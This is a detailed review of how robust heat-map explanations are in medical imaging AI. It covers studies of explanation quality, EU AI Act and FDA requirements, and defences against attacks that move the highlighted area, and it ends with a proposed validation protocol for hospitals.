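*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* makes a more modest claim and supports it with stronger evidence. The reviewers warn that a heat map that highlights the right spot today may not do so in other patients or on other scanners. They cite Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test and Cerekci and colleagues' mammography study. Both are good reasons to distrust a convincing map, but they concern failures that happen without an attacker.

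A 2026 perspective in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, by Savage, Sulam and colleagues, takes a similar position. It puts technical robustness first among three requirements for explanations, ahead of suiting the user and the clinical task. A robust explanation, in this sense, must locate meaningful findings, show how they influence the prediction, and respond logically when the image or the model changes. This is a better standard than requiring only a stable map.

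One of the perspective's examples is a sham program for detecting aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) that found almost none of them. Radiologists who saw its heat maps did no worse than radiologists who saw maps from a program that worked well. They may have ignored the maps, or even the good program's maps may have contained little useful information. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker moved the highlighted area on the heat maps of an otherwise good program.

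Reviews of narrower fields raise the same concern more briefly. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warns that explanation tools can be unstable and sensitive to preprocessing, such as resizing an image or adjusting its brightness. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, which covers a cancer of the gullet, recommends comparing explanations with experts' outlines of the lesion and testing whether they stay stable when the image changes. A manufacturer could meet the stability recommendation by adding a little random noise to the image, which is a much easier test than an attack.

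The older guidelines that reviewers still cite paid little attention to attacks. Van der Velden and colleagues' 2022 survey sorted more than 200 papers by type of explanation and part of the body. Under Jin and colleagues' 2023 guidelines, a clinical explanation should be understandable to clinicians, be clinically relevant, be truthful about the model, have informative plausibility, and not take too long to compute. Jin and colleagues tested 16 heat map methods and found all of them inadequate for clinical use, mainly because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

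Robustness was not a separate requirement, but informative plausibility comes close to it. It means that a map should look wrong when the prediction is wrong, so that clinicians can spot errors. An explanation attack breaks this link by making the map look wrong when the prediction is right. To meet this requirement, manufacturers would have to test altered images as well as ordinary ones.

### How often do researchers measure explanation quality?

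Reviewers can't gather much evidence about robustness because very few of the original studies measure their explanations. The best count comes from *A systematic review on the use of explainability in deep learning systems* (2022), which covers 490 radiology studies. Of the 179 that included an explanation, only one (0.6%) formally measured its quality, although the studies did measure the diagnostic accuracy of their classifiers.

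The share in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* is higher, at 10 of 124 studies (8%), but this is probably an overestimate. For two of the ten, the only measures listed are accuracy and either precision or AUC, which normally describe the classifier, and for a third the table lists only "performance". A fourth is a general analysis of explanation methods whose main finding is that no standard measures exist. It is the only one of the ten with robustness among its measures. Elsewhere, the reviewers write that none of the studies formally evaluated explanations.

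They also compare their figure, 92% of studies without a formal evaluation, with the 76% in van der Velden and colleagues' survey, and conclude that the problem is more severe in their set. The difference doesn't show that practice has got worse, because the two reviews chose their studies differently, and a looser definition of "evaluation" in the earlier survey would be enough to explain the gap.

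Counts of how many studies offer any explanation also depend on the field and on what reviewers accept as an explanation. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of more than 500 studies, 18% offered heat maps or other visualisations. The reviewers also counted example cases as explanations, and 49% of the studies provided these, while 28% provided no explanation of any kind. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 18.8% of studies included an explanation, and most of those used Grad-CAM.

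Reviewers of other fields give fewer numbers but describe the same neglect:

- *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* reports that researchers rarely check the quality of explanation methods, which makes the methods hard to compare.
- *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Oncological Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2024) covers 17 studies of cancer ultrasound with 14 explanation methods. The studies concentrated on the performance of the classifier and did little to assess what the explanations contributed. Ultrasound commonly guides biopsies, so this is a field where the position of the heat matters.
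- *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* is a scoping review that counted user studies, expert evaluation and numerical measures all as forms of validation. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, which covers 371 publications, validation has not kept pace with the spread of explanation methods.

One study in da Silva and colleagues' survey proposed a system for detecting COVID-19 that used both LIME and Grad-CAM. It reported how quickly images travelled through the network, but no test of the explanations. In a study of eye scans, also in the survey, three ophthalmologists looked at the regions the software had selected, without any other information about the patient. They diagnosed the disease almost as well from the five most relevant slices as from the whole scan, but did worse with only the single most relevant region. This tested whether the selection was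 useful, but not whether it would hold up if the image were altered.

Some reviewers confuse the classifier's performance with the explanation's. Alam and colleagues compare explanation methods by F1-score, which combines the share of sick patients a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. They give Grad-CAM 91.2% for COVID-19 and SHAP 87.7% for lung cancer, and attribute Grad-CAM's higher score to its ability to locate disease. But neither method detects disease. The scores apparently belong to the classifiers being explained, so they would be the same even if every heat map were blank. They also come from two different diseases.

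### What does EU law require?

Some reviewers write as if the law already guaranteed explanations. Alam and colleagues describe a "right to explanation" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* describes EU rules as giving everyone the right to understand algorithms that use their data.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives a narrower reading of the law, in which the GDPR imposes transparency duties on certain automated decisions but does not entitle patients to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted diagnosis. This reading is more convincing because the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions applies to those made solely by a machine, and a diagnosis by a radiologist who has looked at the scan usually isn't one. Even a full right to an explanation would not guarantee a correct heat map, because a hospital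 could comply by providing the misdirected one.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is more specific. It treats an AI-based medical device as high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to whether explanations must be robust.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate, robust and secure the system proved to be in testing and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. The article does not require a heat map, so a manufacturer could try to comply with clear instructions and a well-explained probability.

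Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A heat map is one such tool. If faint changes to a scan can make it highlight the wrong place, users will find it harder to interpret the output correctly. The article therefore gives manufacturers a reason to test the map, though it doesn't prescribe a test.

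Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closest to a rule about attacks. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

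This may cover an explanation attack, depending on which part of the article one reads. The altered scan doesn't clearly belong among the inputs the article describes, because the model still diagnoses it correctly. But the software also produces the heat map and shows it to the doctor. If the heat map counts as an output, the attacker has altered an output and the general duty applies.

The second reading fits the article's purpose better, since a doctor may act on the heat map as well as on the probability. But it is not certain, because the Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs and doesn't mention explanations. A manufacturer could argue that the heat map is only an aid to understanding the output.

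Even on the broader reading, Article 15 would not cover everyone who might want to mislead a doctor. A seller who trains a model to produce reassuring heat maps is not an unauthorised third party, so the seller's other duties, such as honest documentation, would have to cover this conduct. It is less clear whether Article 15 would cover a clinician with legitimate access who alters a scan before uploading it to an insurer's software.

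None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. For medical devices, that is a year later than the original date.

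Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use and requires manufacturers to protect it against unauthorised access. Better access control would make it harder to tamper with a scan on its way to the AI software, but the heat map would be just as sensitive to a scan that someone had altered earlier.

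The AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that this right does not extend to medical devices. A patient therefore couldn't use it to demand a heat map or to require that one be robust.

### What does the FDA require?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some programs that support clinical decisions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so a good explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates those programs. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out, this software stays under FDA oversight whatever explanations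 it offers.

The FDA and the health regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom have jointly published two sets of non-binding principles on machine learning that cover what developers should tell users. The first, from 2021, has ten principles of good practice, under which developers should tell users how well a model performs in different groups of patients and what data it learned from. The second, from June 2024, is about transparency, and under it developers should provide information about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, about how the model works.

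A review by Alam and colleagues says the FDA requires methods like Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to offer transparent, clinically interpretable explanations, but neither set of principles contains such a requirement. The review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* cites "FDA 2023 guidance" for a two-second limit on explanations in emergencies, but doesn't identify the document. A hospital that relied on these reviews might wrongly assume that the FDA had checked the heat maps in any product it had cleared.

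The FDA's most relevant advice on heat maps is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency acknowledges that explanation tools and visualisations can increase users' confidence in a model, but warns that they can also seriously mislead users if they are badly designed or not validated for their intended users, so it recommends that manufacturers test them. This comes closer to requiring reliable explanations than anything in the two sets of principles, but it is a recommendation in a draft and does not specify an attack test.

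The same draft discusses cybersecurity separately, and lists model evasion among the threats. In model evasion, someone alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer. As in the AI Act, the description fits an attack on a model's prediction much better than one on its explanation. The draft covers both misleading explanations and manipulated inputs, but does not connect the two.

Binding US cybersecurity law doesn't mention explanations. Since 2023, it has required manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show the FDA reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, and to plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. A regulator could treat an easily moved heat map as one of those weaknesses.

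*Evaluating Explainability*, a journal article from the FDA's medical device centre, proposes a framework for evaluating explanations in medical imaging. It is research and places no obligations on manufacturers. The researchers define an explanation as a representation of how the model works internally, and want it to suit a specific task and level of expertise. They expect users to base decisions on both the explanation and the model's output.

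If clinicians do use both the prediction and the heat map, testing only the prediction for security leaves something they rely on unchecked. Yet under the current US documents, a manufacturer could test thoroughly whether altered scans change the diagnosis, and validate the heat maps on ordinary scans, without ever finding out whether an altered scan can move the highlighted area off a tumour.

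## How can a heat map be protected or checked?

A developer can make a heat map harder to move by smoothing the calculation behind it or by training the network differently, and can sometimes prove that certain pixels will stay highlighted. A hospital can check whether anyone has altered the scan, or use separate software to locate the finding. Researchers have tested most of these protections on everyday photographs or against attacks on the prediction, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work against attacks on medical heat maps.

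### Smoothing the explanation

In the two-pixel example, the network computes max(t, c) as t + ReLU(c − t). Its gradient map jumps from the tumour to the corner because ReLU has a sharp kink. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the kink with softplus when computing the heat map, while the original network still makes the diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore stays as accurate as before. With a sharpness of β = 10, the smoothed score and its gradient are

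S = t + (1/10) ln(1 + e^(10(c − t)))

gradient = (1 − s, s), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(c − t)))

| | Tumour pixel t | Corner pixel c | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with softplus, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.49 | (1, 0) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| Altered | 0.49 | 0.50 | (0, 1) | (0.475, 0.525) |

With smoothing, the same change moves only a twentieth of the importance instead of all of it, but the corner still overtakes the tumour as the hottest pixel. If the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, these two-pixel maps look exactly as they did without smoothing. In a real image, thousands of cold pixels set the bottom of the scale, so the tumour and the corner would both look warm before and after the attack.

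Smoothing makes the map less faithful to the original score, because the map then describes a slightly different function. Suppose t = 0.60 and c = 0.40. The original score doesn't respond to the corner pixel until that pixel brightens by 0.20, so the original map gives it no importance. The smoothed map gives it 12% of the importance with β = 10, and 45% with β = 1. A low β makes the map steadier but can put heat on pixels that the network is not using for this image.

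Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well on photographs. Lowering β restored the original heat maps of images they had manipulated. But it also made the smoothed maps differ more from those of the original network, and made the gradient maps look more like those from LRP and guided backpropagation.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this, the manipulated maps resembled their targets less than in attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though the images had changed about as much or more. Smoothing makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. In the two-pixel example, lowering β from 100 to 10 raises the change needed to shift the same share of the gradient from 0.01 per pixel to 0.10 (about 25 grey levels).

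SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well as softplus smoothing in these tests, although its stability on medical images varied with the network and the measure. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a particular kind of noise. Softplus smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Softplus smoothing also adds no random noise, so the same scan always gives the same map.

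### Training with less curvature

Smoothing only the explanation leaves the network as unstable as before. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) instead changed the training to reduce the network's own curvature. They measured curvature by the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how quickly each pixel's slope changes when any pixel changes. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the smoothed two-pixel example with β = 10, each of the four entries is at most 2.5 in absolute value, so the Hessian's size is at most 5. The attack can therefore change the gradient by at most 0.071, compared with 1.41 for the ReLU version.

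To keep the Hessian small, they added it to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H exactly would take one backward pass through the network per pixel, or 50,176 passes for a CheXNet-sized radiograph. They instead estimated it from random directions, each of which takes about two backward passes. They also trained with softplus and weight decay, a standard technique that keeps the network's weights small.

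They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with networks that reached up to 88% accuracy. Combining all three techniques produced the steadiest maps. But in the main experiment, they disturbed the images with random noise of 0.5% to 2.5% of the brightness range. An attacker's coordinated change can alter a map far more than random noise of the same size, so these results don't show how well the maps would withstand an attack.

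*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that penalties of this kind take a lot of computation and flatten the function only at the training images. It proposes limiting the curvature of each layer instead, and reports no loss of training accuracy.

Low curvature also doesn't guarantee that the hottest pixels stay the hottest, as the softplus example shows. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, give an image example with two altered heat maps. The one that was closer to the original by the usual distance shared only 36% of its 50 hottest pixels, while the other shared 92%. Their training method, R2ET, therefore also rewards a wide gap between the k most important pixels and the rest:

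total loss = classification loss − λ₁ Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖

The sum pairs each of the top k pixels i with each pixel j outside the top k, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms. In the two-pixel example, the gap is 0.05, which the attack can easily reverse. If the gap were 0.80, the same curvature and image change could not reverse it.

Chen and colleagues tested explanation attacks, including one designed to change how the pixels were ranked. They report that R2ET preserved the top-ranked pixels better than curvature penalties or adversarial training did, while retaining accuracy.

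### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for prediction attacks by including them in its training:

minimise over the network's weights: average of max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At each step of adversarial training, the software searches for the small image change that most increases the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst change raises the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. Training therefore pushes most of these slopes towards zero, which tends to produce a cleaner gradient map with fewer hot pixels.

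Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI slices and CT images of lung cancer, using adversarial changes of up to 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, per pixel. Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images of each kind, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to the disease).

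| Images | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard range. The dual version uses separate rescaling parameters for original and altered images.

The improvement is large, and more varied training images don't explain it. One radiologist also rated maps from networks trained on X-rays with random noise. Those maps averaged 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the noise level, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. But the best average in the table is still below 3, the score for a definite but partial match. The ratings also measure how plausible the maps look to a radiologist, not how faithfully they show what the network used.

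Ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the MRI and CT images, which numbered only a few thousand. The AUC fell less on about 191,000 chest X-rays. Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation did not differ significantly from standard training in AUC. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the dual version was about as accurate overall as the standard network, but slightly worse for an enlarged heart, edema and atelectasis.

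Han and colleagues' analysis suggests that the dual version gets its accuracy on ordinary images from one set of parameters and its resistance to altered images from the other. This is a problem in practice because hospital software has no information about which images someone has altered, so it can't reliably choose the right set. If it always uses the set for ordinary images, it may lose much of the protection.

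Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, found sharper maps for skin lesions too, but judged them only by eye. In some failed cases, the maps highlighted hairs or dark areas. The budget used in training strongly affected the maps.

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) measured how well the maps matched fractures on X-rays. They took a standard network and five that other researchers had made robust on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures. Two orthopaedic surgeons marked the important points on 69 X-rays. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of those points that fell within the hottest 15% of the map.

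| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 53.3% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 45.7% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.4% | 60.9% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 24.8% | 40.5% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

A map that marked a random 15% of the image would cover about 15% of the points, so the standard network's Integrated Gradients maps did worse than chance. All the robust networks did better, and they were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays. But they differ from the standard network in other ways. Swin, for example, is a transformer, while the standard network is a ResNet, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from robust training.

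A better match with the lesion doesn't prove that a heat map is more faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues this about explanation regularisation, in which developers add a term to the training loss to steer the heat map.

Han's group and Najafi's group both tested prediction attacks, not explanation attacks. Najafi and colleagues mention that under attack, the robust networks' maps often stayed on important anatomy while a non-robust network's maps shifted, but they give no numbers. The attack also reduced the non-robust network's accuracy to zero, so a shift in its maps is expected.

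One recent result suggests that protecting the prediction may not protect the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training made maps on everyday images more concentrated and steadier under random noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares how much the map changes with how much the network's outputs change. Lower scores are better, and on CIFAR-10 the score for plain gradient maps rose from 2.33 to 2.55. The maps could therefore change while the outputs barely moved, and explanation attacks rely on this.

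Part of this worsening may come from how the score is calculated. Adversarial training makes the outputs change less, so the score can rise even if the maps are no less stable. Bhusal and colleagues improved the score slightly, to 2.54, by blurring the feature maps inside the network. Adversarial training lowered accuracy much more than in Han's study, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a small set of larger photographs.

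### Guarantees for individual pixels

Anani and colleagues developed a method that certifies individual pixels against every image change up to a set size. It works with any explanation method:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute a heat map for each copy, and label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, test whether one label would occur in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. If the evidence is strong enough, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise, colour it grey.

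A certified pixel keeps its label for every image change with an ℓ2 norm below the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 because three quarters of a bell curve lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of R lowers a label's share from τ to one half, so the label remains the more common one under any smaller shift.

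The last column of the table shows how much every value in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image could change at once without the image leaving the radius.

| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Radius R | Change to every value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (the default) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The radius is small compared with the changes used in attacks. Such an image has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of

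√150,528 × 2/255 ≈ 3.0

This norm is about 18 times the radius for σ = 0.25 and 30 times the default radius, so the guarantee does not cover the attack, although the attack might still fail. Even for a radiograph with one brightness value per pixel, the norm is 1.76. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so it can't store a change of 0.07 grey levels. In such a file, the default guarantee covers a change of one level in about 650 of the 150,528 values.

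Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. With τ = 0.75, a radius of 3.0 would need a σ of about 4.5, more than four times the brightness range, which would hide the image. Raising τ also enlarges the radius, but at τ = 0.95 Anani and colleagues could certify no pixels with 100 copies. Even if a pixel gets the same label in all 100, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 93%, and certification at this τ requires more than 95%.

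They tested the method on photographs, not medical images, using 12 explanation methods and five networks. At full resolution, LRP and RISE had the most certified pixels, and most other gradient-based methods had almost none. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes.

A certified map can still be uninformative. Anani and colleagues computed plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of convolutional networks and could certify nearly every pixel. But the maps showed an almost constant grid pattern and located objects no better than chance.

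The method also takes a lot of computing because it needs 100 heat maps per image. For RISE, each map uses 6,000 random masks, so one certified map takes 600,000 runs of the network. At 1,000 runs a second, that is ten minutes per scan. The grey areas could still be useful to clinicians because they show where the method can't certify the map.

### Checking whether someone altered the scan

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) recommends digital signatures, which let a hospital detect tampering with an image without knowing anything about the heat map. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on the whole image, and encrypts it with a private key. The AI software decrypts the hash with the matching public key, computes the hash of the image again and compares the two. If anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level,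 the two hashes will not match.

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field for digital signatures, and some scanners can create them. Checking the signature works against both prediction and explanation attacks, however carefully the attacker chose the change, and doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Hospitals would have to manage the keys and make sure the software checks every signature before it resizes or otherwise processes the image. Routine compression after signing would also make the check fail. Signing the image does not protect against a seller who has trained the model to produce false maps. The finished heat map needs its own signature. Levy and colleagues also recommend encrypting network traffic and keeping systems up to date, so that fewer people can reach the images.

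Software that checks the image itself for tampering has performed poorly. Levy and colleagues tested five published defences for medical imaging, including detectors, against attackers who knew about them. All five failed, and the accuracy of the protected classifiers fell by 50% on average.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer detector for radiology that disturbs the image slightly and compares the predictions. It needs no extra training. The researchers report unusually high detection rates and claim that nobody can design an attack to evade it. Given the record of earlier defences, that claim needs testing by people trying to break the detector. A detector based on predictions may also miss explanation attacks.

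### Comparing methods, or using a separate model

Software could show heat maps from several explanation methods and warn the user when they disagree. But agreement proves little, because an attack on one method can also work on closely related ones, as it did on chest X-rays. Comparing methods from different families is more useful, but an attacker who knows which methods the software compares can search for an image change that fools all of them.

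Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because explanation methods often produce different maps even for unaltered scans. If the warning appears for every third patient, clinicians will start ignoring it. Another option is to average the maps. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which combining several methods often made explanations more robust to manipulated images. However, if one method mostly follows edges in the image, the average will partly follow them too.

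A doctor planning a biopsy needs to know where the lesion is, but a heat map shows which pixels raised a classifier's score. A detection model, which draws a box around the lesion, or a segmentation model locates it directly. On Arun and colleagues' chest X-rays, networks trained to locate the disease did better than every heat map. Developers can also measure these models' errors against expert outlines, although someone must first draw those outlines for the training images.

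Models that outline abnormalities can be attacked too. Levy and colleagues attacked a protected one for brain MRI, and its overlap score fell from 82.9 to 18.5 out of 100. The outline also doesn't explain the classifier's diagnosis, because a separate model produces it, so the screen should label it as a location rather than a reason. If the classifier reports a tumour and the other model finds none, a radiologist should check the scan again.

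### A test before showing heat maps to clinicians

The procedure below combines findings from published experiments and is not an established standard. Its numbers are judgement calls, and a hospital may have good reasons to choose stricter ones.

1. Collect scans from the hospital's own machines, with the findings outlined by experts. Keep going until there are 200 that the classifier gets right and where the hottest point of the map is inside the outline. Record how many other correctly classified scans had the hottest point outside it.
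2. Compute each map twice without changing the scan, to see how much it varies by itself. Then repeat it after random noise of up to 2/255 and after the kinds of compression and contrast changes that occur in the hospital.
3. Run explanation attacks with budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Require the diagnosis to stay the same and its probability to stay within five percentage points. Try to move the heat off the finding, and also to a believable wrong place that a radiologist has chosen.
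4. Run the reverse attack, which changes the diagnosis and keeps the map the same.
5. After each change, record whether the hottest point is still inside the outline and what share of the total heat is there. Report SSIM as well, but don't rely on it alone.
6. On unaltered scans, run the weight randomisation test. Then hide the hot areas and see whether the score falls.

The attacks in steps 3 and 4 must be strong enough for the test to be informative. For a ReLU network, testers should run the search on a copy that uses softplus instead of ReLU, then test the finished images on the original. They should start the search from several random points, average over the noise in methods like SmoothGrad, and account for every protection in the product. A hospital usually lacks the access this requires, so it could ask the seller for the results, preferably from an independent laboratory.

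*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that hiding the hot areas by filling them with a fixed value can distort the result, since the score may fall just because the image looks unnatural. For vision transformers, it recommends leaving the hidden patches out of the attention calculation.

The hospital or developer should not display the heat map if any of these is true:

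- On all the outlined scans, including those set aside in step 1, the map locates findings no better than one average picture shown for every patient.
- The map barely changes when random numbers replace the learned weights.
- Random noise or ordinary image degradation moves the hottest point outside the outline in more than 5% of the 200 scans while the diagnosis stays the same.
- An explanation attack with a budget of 2/255 does so in more than 5% of them.

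If the reverse attack succeeds in more than 5% of the scans, clinicians should not use the map to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, even if it passes the other tests.

If none of the 200 maps fails under an attack, the true failure rate for similar scans is probably below 1.5%, but only for that attack. A stronger attack could still succeed, and any update to the classifier, the explanation method or the image processing requires a new test. If the map fails, the software can show the probability without it, and a separately tested detection or segmentation model can provide the location of the disease.
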